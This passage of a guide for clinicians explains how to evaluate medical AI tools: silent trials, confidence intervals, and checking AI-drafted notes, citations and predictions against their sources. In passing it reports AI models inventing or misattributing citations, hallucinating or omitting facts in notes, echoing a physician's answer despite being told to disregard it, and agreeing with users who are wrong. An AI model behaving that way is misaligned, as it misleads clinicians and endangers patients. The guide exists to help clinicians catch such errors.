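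Developers may keep publishing the information voluntarily, but a hospital that wants to be sure of getting it has to require it in the contract. A reasonable clause would cover the seven items in the table and require the developer to tell the hospital before the version changes. A hospital that already has access to the source attributes can save a copy before the duty ends, though the copy will describe only the version in use at the time.

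In the European Union, Article 13 of the AI Act will require makers of high-risk AI systems to supply instructions that state the system's intended purpose and accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups and the data used to train it. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that the Act's duties for high-risk systems will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned. The amendment that moved the date came into force in July 2026, according to Cooley, another law firm. It also lets the European Commission limit duties that repeat what medical device law already requires, so the final requirements for device makers may be narrower than those in Article 13.

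### Why a published figure may not transfer

Even a complete and accurate document describes how the tool performed somewhere else. The positive predictive value is the figure most likely to change at a new site, because it depends on how common the condition is there.

Suppose a tool's maker reports a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%, both measured in a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the condition. A general practice where 2% of patients have it then buys the tool. The table shows the results the clinic and the practice would each get in 1,000 patients if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

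| | Specialist clinic (20%) | General practice (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 170 | 17 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 68% | 15% |
| Unflagged patients who have the condition | 30 of 750 (4%) | 3 of 885 (0.3%) |

About two in three of the tool's flags are correct in the specialist clinic, but only about one in seven are correct in the general practice, even though the tool is just as good at telling sick patients from healthy ones. A general practice doctor who had read only the headline figure of 68% might send many healthy people for tests they don't need. However, a patient without a flag is much less likely to have the condition in the general practice than in the specialist clinic.

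A clinician can do this calculation for her own patients with one multiplication. Dividing the sensitivity by the false alarm rate gives 0.85/0.10, or 8.5, and a flag multiplies the odds of disease by that number. If 5% of her patients have the condition, the odds are 1 to 19 before the tool runs and 8.5 to 19 after a flag, which is a probability of 31%. She needs only a rough idea of how common the condition is among the patients she would use the tool on.

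The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in general practice, but they may not. Patients there often have earlier or milder disease, which may be harder to detect.

*Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology* explains that a tool for reading tissue slides can perform differently between laboratories because of how staff fix and stain the tissue, which scanner they use and how much the software compresses the images. A model trained mainly on data from academic medical centres may do badly at a community hospital. The College of American Pathologists therefore distinguishes between verification, a technical test on selected data under controlled conditions, and validation, a test of the whole process on real specimens at the site that will use the tool. The impressive figures in publications often come from verification.

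### How to run a silent trial

In a silent trial, a fixed version of the tool processes current patients' data while its outputs stay hidden from the people treating them. *STEP* (2026), a paper about software for running such trials in pathology, cites a review that found 75 silent trials in 16 countries.

A silent trial can reveal problems that a test on old records would miss. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* notes that it also shows whether the inputs arrive reliably, how much data is missing in real time, and whether delays or the number of alerts would make the tool impractical.

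*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes AI Consult, an LLM tool that comments on clinicians' decisions at Penda, a group of primary care clinics in Kenya. It reports that slow systems kept many clinicians from getting the tool's feedback in near-real time. The team had not found this problem in testing before deployment and learned of it by watching clinicians at work. A silent trial can catch some of these delays if it records when each output would have reached the screen.

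The trial should include every eligible patient in turn. If staff choose the patients, they will tend to choose clear cases with complete records, and the tool will look better than it is. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, of a model that predicts how long a child will stay. Researchers ran the model on all 1,052 admissions to the hospital's heart services between January and June 2024. Patients whom the tool can't score because of missing data should also stay in the count, since the tool will give no warning about them in practice.

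Before the trial starts, the hospital should write down how it will define the outcome and which threshold it will use. Dutta and colleagues found with the Epic model that the choice of definition can change how accurate a tool appears. A hospital that chose its definition after seeing such results could easily, and unintentionally, pick one that makes the tool look better. The same could happen with the threshold, because among many possible thresholds a few will look good by luck. If the hospital uses the trial to choose a threshold, it should test that threshold on another group of patients. It should also ask the vendor not to update the model until testing ends, because an update would mix results from two versions.

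Hiding the outputs prevents the distortions that arise when doctors act on a prediction. At Great Ormond Street, the system made each prediction on admission and stored it where clinicians could not see it. Before the trial, nobody knows whether the tool's warnings would help the hospital's patients, and those patients receive the same care they would have without it. Some staff may still feel uneasy about leaving warnings unread.

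The reference standard should also be independent of the tool. This was easy at Great Ormond Street, because the hospital records how long each child stays and nobody has to judge it. For a condition like sepsis or pneumonia, someone may have to read the chart and decide whether the patient had it, and that person should not see the tool's output. A reviewer who knows that the tool flagged a patient may search the chart for signs of infection and find some. It is safer for two clinicians to read each chart separately and for a third to settle any disagreements.

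Reviewers should also check the charts of unflagged patients, because the patients the tool missed are among them. This takes up most of the review time. At ten minutes a chart, one reviewer needs about 167 hours for 1,000 patients. A hospital can save time by reviewing all the flagged patients and a random sample of the others, but it will learn less about the misses.

Finally, the hospital should compare results between groups of patients. It should choose in advance a few groups it has reason to worry about, such as people with cancer or patients whose scans come from an older machine. If it checks thirty groups afterwards, one or two will probably look bad by chance. The Great Ormond Street team also grouped its results by month, which can show whether a model is getting worse over time.

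*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* proposes a silent phase for models that would help choose heart drugs. This phase would also measure calibration and how often patients are of a kind the model does not support. The second measure is useful for any tool, because it shows the hospital how often staff will have to manage without a usable output.

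### A worked example

Suppose a hospital runs a tool silently on 1,000 consecutive patients. The maker claims a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%. Two clinicians who haven't seen the outputs review every chart and find that 50 patients had the condition.

| | Condition | No condition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the tool | 36 | 95 | 131 |
| Not flagged | 14 | 855 | 869 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

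The tool flagged 36 of the 50, so its sensitivity in this trial is 72%. Another 50 patients would have given a slightly different figure, so the hospital should also calculate a 95% confidence interval, the range of true sensitivities that fit the result reasonably well. Wilson's method, a standard one, gives an interval of about 58% to 83%, which excludes the claimed 85%. If the tool caught 85% of cases here, it would find 36 or fewer out of 50 only about 1.3% of the time.

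The specificity is 90%, as the maker claimed, with an interval of about 88% to 92%. This interval is much narrower because it is based on 950 patients instead of 50. The positive predictive value is 36 of 131, or 27%, and staff would get about 13 alerts for every 100 patients.

The shortfall in sensitivity doesn't show that the maker was dishonest. The hospital's patients may differ from those in the maker's study, or the hospital may have defined the condition more broadly. The record system may also be sending the tool incomplete data, much as SystmOne sent the wrong codes to a sound QRISK2 formula. The easiest next step is to read the 14 missed charts. If nine of them lacked a blood result that the tool needs, the hospital may be able to fix the connection and run a second trial.

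The hospital could also lower the threshold to catch more cases, which would mean more false alarms. Or it could decide that 72% is good enough, depending on how many cases the staff find without the tool, and how early. To help judge this, the hospital can compare the time of each flag in the trial with the time when a doctor first acted. If doctors had already started treatment in 30 of the 36 flagged cases, the tool would have given useful warning in only six.

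If the tool had found 40 of the 50 cases, its sensitivity would be 80%, with an interval of about 67% to 89%. This result fits the maker's claim, but it fits a true sensitivity of 70% just as well, so the hospital could not say it had confirmed the claim. To narrow the interval to about five percentage points on either side, the hospital would need roughly 250 patients with the condition, or about 5,000 patients in all.

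Accuracy is even harder to estimate for subgroups because they contain fewer patients. Suppose 10 of the 50 patients with the condition also had cancer, and the tool flagged 6 of them (60%), compared with 30 of the other 40 (75%). The difference could easily be due to chance, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely, at about 31% to 83% for the cancer patients and 60% to 86% for the others. The hospital has a reason to collect more cases of the condition in people with cancer, and until it has them it should not assume that the tool works equally well for both groups.

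*AI as an intervention* treats the silent trial as a way to measure a model's behaviour safely before a trial that measures patient outcomes. A good result in a silent trial would not show that patients benefit, since nobody acted on the outputs. A hospital can study whether clinicians respond sensibly to the alerts only by showing them the alerts.

### What a small clinic can do

A clinic that tests the tool on 200 suitable patients over a year, 5% of whom have the condition, would have about 10 cases. If the tool found 7 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 40% to 89%. The clinic still couldn't tell whether the tool was poor or performed as well as its maker claims.

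The easiest alternative is to ask the vendor which customers have tested the tool on their own patients, then ask those customers for their results. The results are most useful if the other site has similar patients and uses the same version, threshold and record system. A large university hospital's figures may not apply to a rural practice, but the practice can at least recalculate the positive predictive value for its own patients.

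Several small clinics can also run a trial together. Five clinics with 10 cases each would have the 50 cases used in the worked example, if all five define the outcome the same way and follow the same rules for choosing patients. The combined figure could hide a fault at one clinic, such as a bad connection to its record system, so each clinic should still check that its own data reach the tool correctly.

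Old records are another source of cases. If the tool can process them, a clinic can run it on the last 50 patients in whom doctors confirmed the condition, which might mean going back five years. The clinic should give the tool only what the record contained before the diagnosis, because a record that already mentions the treatment makes the prediction too easy. Even then, the tool will probably do better on this test than in practice, because these are the cases that somebody recognised. The test also doesn't measure false alarms. But it could show within a few days that the tool misses many cases, such as 20 of the 50.

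A clinic can estimate the false alarm rate from a short silent run. In 200 patients, about 190 would not have the condition. If the tool flagged 19 of those, the false alarm rate would be 10%, with an interval of about 6% to 15%. That is precise enough for the clinic to decide whether it can cope with the alerts. The clinic would also learn how often the tool gives no output because data are missing, and how long the outputs take to arrive.

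If a clinic can do none of this, it can refuse the tool or confine it to decisions where a missed case would do little harm. For example, it might use a risk score to decide the order in which a nurse reviews the day's test results, as long as she reviews all of them before going home. A patient with a wrongly low score would wait a few hours longer, but the nurse would still read the result.

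## Checking generated text against its sources

Generated text is easier to check than a risk score because clinicians can usually compare it with its source. They can compare a visit note with a recording or at least their fresh memory of the visit, a discharge document with the chart, and an answer with citations with the cited papers. This can reveal a mistake the same day, before anyone knows what happens to the patient. But the comparison takes time, and clinicians who just read the draft looking for mistakes miss many of them.

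A thorough check has five steps:

1. Confirm that the source exists.
2. Compare each claim that affects care with the source.
3. Look for omissions, starting from the source and not from the draft.
4. Judge whether the text interprets the source correctly.
5. Ask whether the conclusion fits this patient.

Ashoo divides checking an AI answer into checking its sources, interpretation and conclusion, and considers only the sources easy to check. He includes no step for finding omissions, which matter less in an answer to a question than in a note that others will rely on.

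### Real papers that don't support the claim

A doctor can confirm the source of a note or summary in seconds, just by checking that the text is about the right patient and includes the latest results, but checking citations takes more work.

Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026), in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, gave LLMs 36 scenarios about rare nerve and muscle diseases and looked up every citation number in PubMed, the main index of medical papers. When told to cite a paper for every claim, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced 577 different numbers. Of these, 34 (6%) did not exist and 455 (79%) belonged to papers in unrelated fields. The other 88 belonged to papers about neuromuscular disease, which may not have supported the claims. A doctor who only confirmed that each number led to a real paper would have accepted 94% of them. Reading the titles would have exposed most of the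 wrong citations.

These models answered without searching the literature, and a tool that searches it first should do better. Ahmed and colleagues built one, and every reference number it gave led to a paper in the right field. They then had another LLM compare 200 of the tool's claims with the abstracts cited for them. The abstract directly stated the claim in 53% of cases, contradicted it in 1%, and covered the right topic without stating the claim in the rest. The paper reports 99% agreement, which generously includes the claims that the abstracts did not state, although the full articles may support some of them.

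Vague references are slow to check. One model cited "Wolfe et al., 2016", which matches more than 600 papers in PubMed. Researchers estimate that tracing such a reference takes two to five minutes. A busy doctor can reasonably treat a claim as unsupported if the tool doesn't point to a specific passage.

### Comparing claims with the chart

The best evidence on how doctors correct drafts in real care comes from a trial in a paediatric emergency department, published as a preprint in October 2026. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the trial. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to receive discharge documents that either staff assembled from a standard template or an LLM drafted for a doctor to review. They analysed 117 documents, 58 of them drafted by the LLM.

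The doctors removed 18 of the 22 additions in the drafts that the record did not support (82%), but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly (27%). The true rates are uncertain with such small numbers, but the 95% confidence intervals (61% to 93% and 13% to 48%) do not overlap.

An invented symptom stands out to a doctor who examined the child an hour ago, but a wrong expansion of an abbreviation is harder to notice because it puts a real medical term where she expects to find what she wrote. If she wrote "MS" for mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, and the draft says "multiple sclerosis", she may misread it as what she meant. To catch the error, she has to look at the original abbreviation and ask what it stood for.

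The doctors removed unsupported additions far more often than the junior clinicians in the GPT-4o simulation detected hallucinations, perhaps because the doctors knew the patients. If a doctor is estimating the probability that she will notice an error, 0.8 may be fair for invented facts about a patient she has just seen, but 0.3 is closer for wrong expansions.

The trial's assessors judged that none of the errors left in the final records had serious consequences. However, finding no serious errors in 58 documents is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 5% of documents.

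### Why a count of edits is misleading

The doctors in this trial edited 48 of the 58 drafts but missed 16 wrong expansions and 4 unsupported additions. A hospital that tracked only how many drafts they edited might wrongly conclude that they were reviewing the drafts carefully.

Many edits don't correct errors. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians correct names, doses and test details, but also turn paragraphs into bullet lists, move surgical history to its own heading and delete repetition. A doctor may make thirty changes to layout and wording without comparing a single sentence with the chart, or may compare every sentence and change only one dose. A fall in the number of edits over a year may mean that the drafts have improved or that doctors have stopped reading them.

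Editing can make a note less complete. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues had six emergency physicians in South Korea write notes on 50 cases with and without an LLM. According to JUCM, an urgent care journal, the LLM's drafts scored 4.34 out of 5 for completeness before editing and 4.23 after. The gap is small, and some of the deletions may have been sensible.

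Review helps overall. In a pilot trial reported in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026), 17 eye doctors in Kyoto wrote discharge summaries and referral letters for six simulated patients. Experts who did not know how each document had been produced rated the LLM's draft summaries 6.0 out of 10 and the versions edited by a doctor 7.8. Referral letters scored 5.3 before editing and 8.0 after. When doctors wrote without the LLM, their summaries scored 6.9 and their referral letters 6.8. Only one expert rated each case, so these scores depend on individual taste.

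### Why omissions escape a reader who starts from the draft

Suppose a woman sees her doctor about a cough, and an AI scribe drafts this note:

> Dry cough for three weeks, worse at night. No fever. Started ramipril five weeks ago. Cough is probably a side effect of ramipril. Stop ramipril and start losartan 50 mg daily. Blood test for kidney function and potassium in two weeks.

The doctor compares each sentence with what she remembers. All six are true, so she signs. The table shows what she would have found if she had started from the conversation instead.

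| Said during the visit | In the draft |
|---|---|
| Dry cough for three weeks, worse at night | Yes |
| No fever | Yes |
| Coughed up a streak of blood last week | No |
| Started ramipril, a blood pressure drug, five weeks ago | Yes |
| Ramipril probably explains the cough | Yes |
| Change to losartan 50 mg daily | Yes |
| Blood test in two weeks | Yes |
| Chest X-ray this week because of the blood | No |

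Each omission makes the other harder to notice. If the draft had mentioned the blood, a reader would wonder why nobody had ordered an X-ray, and if it had mentioned only the X-ray, a reader would wonder what it was for. Without either, the note describes a common drug side effect and a sensible response to it, so a colleague who sees the woman a month later has no reason to ask about the X-ray.

Checking the draft more slowly would not help much, because there is no false sentence to find. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes, also notes that the reader has to recognise that something is missing.

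A doctor can start from the source without listening to a recording. Before opening the draft, she can jot down the four or five things the note has to contain, then look for each one. For a discharge summary, she can check that it includes each item from the chart's medication list, problem list and pending results. None of the trials described here tested this habit, but it would probably have caught both omissions in the example above. A doctor is unlikely to forget within minutes that she ordered an X-ray for blood.

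### How often generated notes are wrong

The most detailed count of errors comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had GPT-4 write 450 notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations, using 18 set-ups. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript with the note. A senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

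| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 1.47% of sentences in the notes | 3.45% of sentences in the transcripts |
| Number in 450 notes | 191 | 1,712 |
| Major | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Major per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

The notes studied by Asgari and colleagues had more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, so a doctor who checks only for invented content would miss most of the major errors. The paper emphasises that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, but omissions were much more common. Some of the omitted sentences may have concerned the same fact, so the number of missing facts is probably lower than the number of omissions in the table.

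A rate per sentence also makes hallucinations sound rarer than they are. The notes averaged 29 sentences, so if hallucinations fell on sentences at random, a rate of 1.47% would put at least one in about 35% of notes.

This partly explains why published rates differ so much. Another reason is disagreement about what counts as a hallucination. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) cites hallucination rates of 15% to 35% in generated notes and argues that strict definitions wrongly include ordinary clinical inference. If a patient reports burning when she urinates and the note reads "dysuria", few doctors would call it an error, even though nobody said that word. They might disagree about "urinary tract infection". The argument is reasonable, but it comes from a company that sells documentation software and would benefit from a looser definition.

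Error rates depend on the set-up as well as the model. When Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 extract a list of facts before writing, 25 notes contained 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions. Of their two best set-ups, one produced 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions, and the other produced 2 major hallucinations and no major omissions. These best results may be too favorable, because the team refined the instructions on the same kind of consultations they used for testing, and some of the set-ups came from their own product. Even so, a hospital can't assume that a published error rate applies to its scribe just because both use the same model.

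Newer tools also leave out information. In a 2026 pilot at Stanford, described in TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, physicians gave feedback on 100 hospital summaries drafted with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%, and rated 88% as having no potential for harm. The researchers say physicians could identify the omissions during review, but physicians could report only the ones they noticed, so the 25% should be taken as a minimum.

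*OmitEHR* (2026) suggests that the true figure could be far above that minimum. The paper describes a program that compares a generated hospital summary with the record and lists ten things that may be missing. Two clinicians judged the lists for 25 summaries, and 24 of the lists included at least one omission that both considered clinically meaningful. The results are not directly comparable with Stanford's because the summaries and definitions differed, but readers probably confirm many more omissions when something points them out.

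Human-written notes also contain mistakes, with an average of one error and four omissions per note, according to an earlier estimate that Asgari and colleagues cite. UA.News' *In 95% of cases, doctors chose AI-generated discharge summaries* reports that reviewers comparing summaries of 60 long hospital stays found fewer omissions in the LLM's versions than in the human-written ones. A draft can therefore still need checking even when it is better than what the doctor would have written.

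### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how physicians use citations. Their tool, CORA, searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then shows its answer with the passages it relied on. Forty-six physicians each worked through 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and passages, rated whether each passage supported the answer, and gave a final answer. Nobody told them whether CORA was right.

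Participants' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they used CORA. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The study had no group that reconsidered the questions without CORA, so some of the gain could have come simply from thinking about each question a second time.

Chanda and colleagues examined how physicians used CORA's advice in cases where following it would change the result. Physicians switched to the right answer 64% of the time when they were wrong and CORA was right, and they kept the right answer 65% of the time when CORA was wrong. Always deferring to CORA would have made these rates 100% and 0%, so the physicians were using some judgment. The rates differed depending on whether the physician thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer.

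| | Support seen | No support seen |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

CORA almost never led physicians to abandon a right answer when they saw no support, but they did so in 15 of the 23 cases where they saw support.

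They had good reason to rely on the citations. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters thought the citations supported its answer, and on 66% of the others. Apparent support is good evidence on average, but a doctor who relies on it will catch wrong answers only when their citations look poor.

The study doesn't prove that the citations caused the physicians to give in. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already found the answer convincing may have rated them more favorably. The figure of 35% also rests on only 23 decisions, with a confidence interval of 17% to 53%. Settling the question would take an experiment that varies the citations.

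Chanda and colleagues explain that a passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without containing the fact that makes the answer correct. A clinician can test for this by imagining a rival answer. The passage supports neither answer if it would seem to support both equally well.

Suppose an AI tool recommends 5 mg of apixaban, a blood thinner, twice a day for a patient with atrial fibrillation who is 84 and weighs 52 kg. It cites a guideline that gives this dose. But the guideline's next sentence halves the dose for patients who meet two of three conditions: age 80 or over, weight of 60 kg or less, and a raised creatinine level, a sign of poor kidney function. A doctor who stops at the matching sentence will think the answer is well supported. If she reads on, she will see that the tool left out the exception, but she still has to know her patient's age and weight to recognize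 that it applies.

Ashoo warns that a recommendation can be wrong even if every citation and every individual statement is right. He notes that there is little direct evidence on how well physicians catch such errors.

### Automated fact-checkers

Software can do some of this checking. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes a typical design, which splits a summary into separate statements and labels each one as supported or not supported by the patient's record. A well-known example is VeriFact, which Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) developed at Stanford. Ahmed and colleagues quote a figure of 92.7% for its agreement with clinicians.

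That figure is encouraging, but most statements in a summary are usually true, so agreement, like overall accuracy, can be high even if a program catches few errors. A hospital should ask what share of false statements the program catches (its sensitivity) and how many true statements it wrongly flags.

The checker also needs access to the source. Ahmed and colleagues found that LLMs asked to judge citations accepted fabricated ones because they had no way to look them up. A simple PubMed search would have done better.

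Programs that start from the draft tend to miss omissions, just as people do. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) calls this omission blindness. The remedy for both is to start from the source. *One note in three* (2026), a study of three AI scribes in use, describes a check that lists the facts in the transcript and looks for each one in the note. In a test where the researchers knew which notes were missing a fact, the check caught 24.6% of those notes and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones.

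Suppose 300 of 1,000 notes have an important omission. At those rates, the program would flag 74 of them and 19 complete notes, so about four in five flagged notes would have an important omission. But it would miss the other 226 notes with omissions. An unflagged note would still have a 25% chance of an important omission, only slightly lower than the 30% before the check. The program is useful for finding omissions that a doctor might miss, but the absence of a flag is almost no reason to skip the review. *One note in three* adds that the settings did not transfer from the test notes to the scribes' own notes, so each hospital would have to adjust them.

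*OmitEHR* ranks possible omissions instead of deciding which ones to flag, but the doctor has to read the list. Both clinicians confirmed 71 of the 250 candidates (28%), and at least one of them confirmed 141 (56%). They therefore disagreed on about half of the omissions that either of them thought mattered, and no program can settle that for them. These figures also don't measure how many omissions the program failed to list.

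More elaborate systems that search a whole record are not yet dependable either. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 of them on questions such as whether staff had followed a protocol, and the best got 76.1% right. All of them too often gave a definite answer when the record could not support one.

### What a full check costs

Suppose an AI draft saves a doctor 4 minutes of writing per note, and a full check against the source takes 3 minutes. Over 20 notes a day, she saves 20 minutes if she checks them all, compared with 80 if she signs without checking. If checking and correcting takes 4.5 minutes per note, the average editing time that *For the record* gives for simulated notes, she loses 10 minutes a day. A hospital that fills the 80 minutes with extra appointments leaves her no time to check.

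Most measured savings are smaller than 4 minutes. In a randomised trial with 238 doctors in Los Angeles, reported in HealthDay's *Background AI Scribe Can Help Doctors During Patient Visits* (2025), a scribe called Nabla cut documentation time by 41 seconds per note, while time in the control group fell by 18 seconds. That 23-second difference adds up to about 8 minutes over 20 notes. Physicians at Stanford saved an average of 2.9 minutes per discharge summary, which could have been due to chance, but nearly a third of them believed they were saving more than 15 minutes. In the Kyoto trial, doctors who edited drafts spent about a minute less on summaries and nearly a minute more on referrals, but neither difference was statistically significant.

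These figures already include whatever checking the doctors did, so it would be wrong to subtract the full time of a check from them. But if the doctors in Los Angeles were mostly skimming, an extra half minute of checking per note would have used up the whole gain. Song and colleagues report that the median writing time in Korea fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds, which leaves little time to compare a note with the chart.

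In Kyoto, the edited drafts scored higher than documents that doctors wrote alone, and doctors in both US studies reported less burnout on average. A hospital may find drafts worth paying for on these grounds, even if they don't save time.

### What to check first when time is short

A doctor with one minute to check a draft note should first recall what the note must include, before reading the draft affects her memory of the visit. In the notes Asgari and colleagues studied, 55% of the major omissions concerned the patient's current problems and 35% concerned the medical, family or social history. New symptoms, allergies and existing conditions are therefore good things to look for.

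She should then read the plan, because major hallucinations were most common there and other people will act on it. She should compare its drug names, doses, tests and follow-up dates with the orders in the chart.

The next things to check are statements that something is absent, such as "no chest pain" or "no known allergies". About 30% of the hallucinations in the same study were false negations, which often contradicted what someone had said in the consultation. False negations are easy to skim past because notes contain so many true ones. Clinicians can also check expanded abbreviations at this stage, given how many the paediatric doctors missed, along with any mention of left or right. Layout and wording can be checked last.

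When an answer cites its sources, the doctor can pick out the one claim that would change the treatment and read the cited passage, along with the sentences around it. If she can't find the passage in a minute or two, looking the question up in her usual guideline or drug reference will probably be quicker.

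## Checking a prediction, image finding or recommendation

A doctor can check a discharge summary against the chart, but she has no text to check a sepsis score of 43 against, or a mark on a scan, or a forecast of how a patient will respond to chemotherapy. A biopsy or the patient's later course may show whether the output was right, but she often has to act before then. Several checks can give her indirect signs that an output is wrong, though researchers have seldom tested these checks on outputs known to be wrong.

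### Recording one's own judgement first

The easiest check is for the clinician to write down her own answer before she looks at the tool's. One line is enough, such as "probably heart failure, 70%". If the two answers differ, she knows at least one is wrong. Without the note, she may find the tool's answer reasonable and believe she would have said the same.

Suppose a tool gives the wrong diagnosis in 10% of cases, a clinician working alone does so in 25%, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, both would be right in 675 and both wrong in 25. Only the tool would be wrong in 75, and only the clinician in 225. When just one of them is right, it is the tool three times out of four, so if they disagree, this clinician should look again before overruling the tool. If they agree, the shared answer is wrong in at most 25 of 700 cases, or about 4%.

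The check fails when the clinician and the AI make the same mistake, which is more likely in practice than in this example because some cases are hard for both. The check also requires the clinician to have an answer of her own, and she may not have one if she can't identify a rash, for example, or if an alert reaches her before she has thought about the patient.

Physicians in Xu and colleagues' dermatology experiments deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports the same for lay people. But deferring to a good tool can also improve a clinician's results. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared showing the AI's answer before and after the physician's own, with 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. They had an hour to work through up to six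 written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to compare its reasoning with the doctor's. Twenty-seven saw the AI's diagnoses before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary references, and could revise their answers after reading the AI's reply.

The physicians who answered first scored 75% before they saw the AI's reply and 82% afterwards. Those who saw the AI's diagnoses first scored 85%. The three-point gap between the groups could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, which would matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies, and the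 only one that varied the order also found better performance when the AI went first.

These results offer little evidence about catching errors, because the AI alone scored 87% in Everett and colleagues' trial, well above the unaided physicians, and the researchers planted no mistakes in its advice. Under those conditions a physician usually gains by following the AI, and anything that makes her more independent may lower her score. Among the physicians who answered first, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they read the AI's reply and fell in 12, so writing an answer down first evidently doesn't stop people from abandoning a good one.

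In the trial, the physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, which is an easy mistake to make. In a sample of 29 of these cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in 29 cases where the AI had gone first. The researchers made this comparison after the trial and the samples are small, but they also report that the model sometimes followed the physician's answer even when explicitly told to disregard it. A clinician can avoid the problem by keeping her answer on paper and giving the tool only the facts of the case.

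### Checking the input data

Some errors come from the data rather than the model, like the misread codes behind SystmOne's QRISK2 scores. If the tool shows the values it used, the clinician can check them against the patient. The likely problems are simple mistakes, such as a weight in pounds where the tool expects kilograms, a potassium result from last week, or another patient's scan.

Missing values are harder to spot because software may fill them in. *DITTO*, the digital twin for head and neck cancer, opens with an average value selected for every feature. If the user forgets to enter the smoking history, the prediction is for a patient with an average smoking history, and it looks just like one based on complete information. Physicians who tried an early version asked for the inputs to always stay visible, which seems sensible for any such tool.

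A clinician can check an LLM's recommendation by comparing the facts it repeats with the facts of the case. One physician in Everett and colleagues' trial noticed that the AI had described a patient as having a fever. The patient had felt feverish, but the recorded temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. When the physician pointed this out, the AI agreed at once. It was right to agree, but its agreement alone would have been weak evidence that the physician was correct, since LLMs also tend to agree with users who are wrong.

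If the tool allows it, the clinician can change one input and run it again. If the predicted bleeding risk falls when she adds a blood thinner, the prediction is suspect. But many tools take their inputs straight from the patient's record without showing them to her, and a model can still give a wrong answer when every input is correct.

### Asking whether the patient resembles those in the tests

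Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used a neural network that classifies X-rays of the arm or hand as normal or abnormal. It did well on images from the collection of about 40,000 it was trained on, but it was right on only 12 of 21 examinations from a hospital in Australia, hardly better than guessing.

A clinician can compare her patient with the population described in the tool's documentation. This will catch an obvious mismatch, such as a teenager scored by a model trained on data from adults, but it won't flag a patient whose age, illness and earlier treatment are each common in the training data but rarely occur there together.

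Software can make a finer comparison. *DITTO* was trained on data from 526 people who had radiotherapy for throat cancer at the MD Anderson Cancer Center between 2003 and 2013. It uses the model's internal summary of a new patient's features to calculate how far the patient is from that group. It shows a thumbs-up beside the recommendation if the distance is below the group's 75th percentile, and a thumbs-down otherwise. The developers first tried a histogram, but physicians disagreed about whether a position in the middle or on the left was best.

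The icon is easier to read, though its cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. About a quarter of the patients the model learned from would get a thumbs-down, whether or not the model did worse on them. The distance also reflects only the features the model has. In one case, DITTO advised against chemotherapy during radiation, but the most similar earlier patients had all received it. The clinician and researchers reviewing the case suggested that the doctors' preferences might explain this, or something recorded only in the notes, such as a patient having a single kidney.

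DITTO's second prediction comes from a simpler model based on the most similar earlier patients, and it can be very different from the twin's. For one patient, the twin predicted an 89% chance of survival with high confidence. But only 40% of the similar patients had lived two years, and none of those who had received chemotherapy during radiation had lived five years.

A clinician who saw only the 89% would have had no reason to hesitate. But the lower number could be the misleading one, because such a comparison can include as few as five treated and five untreated patients. The treated patients here also had more advanced tumours. The disagreement shows that the case needs thought, but the clinician still has to work out which number to believe.

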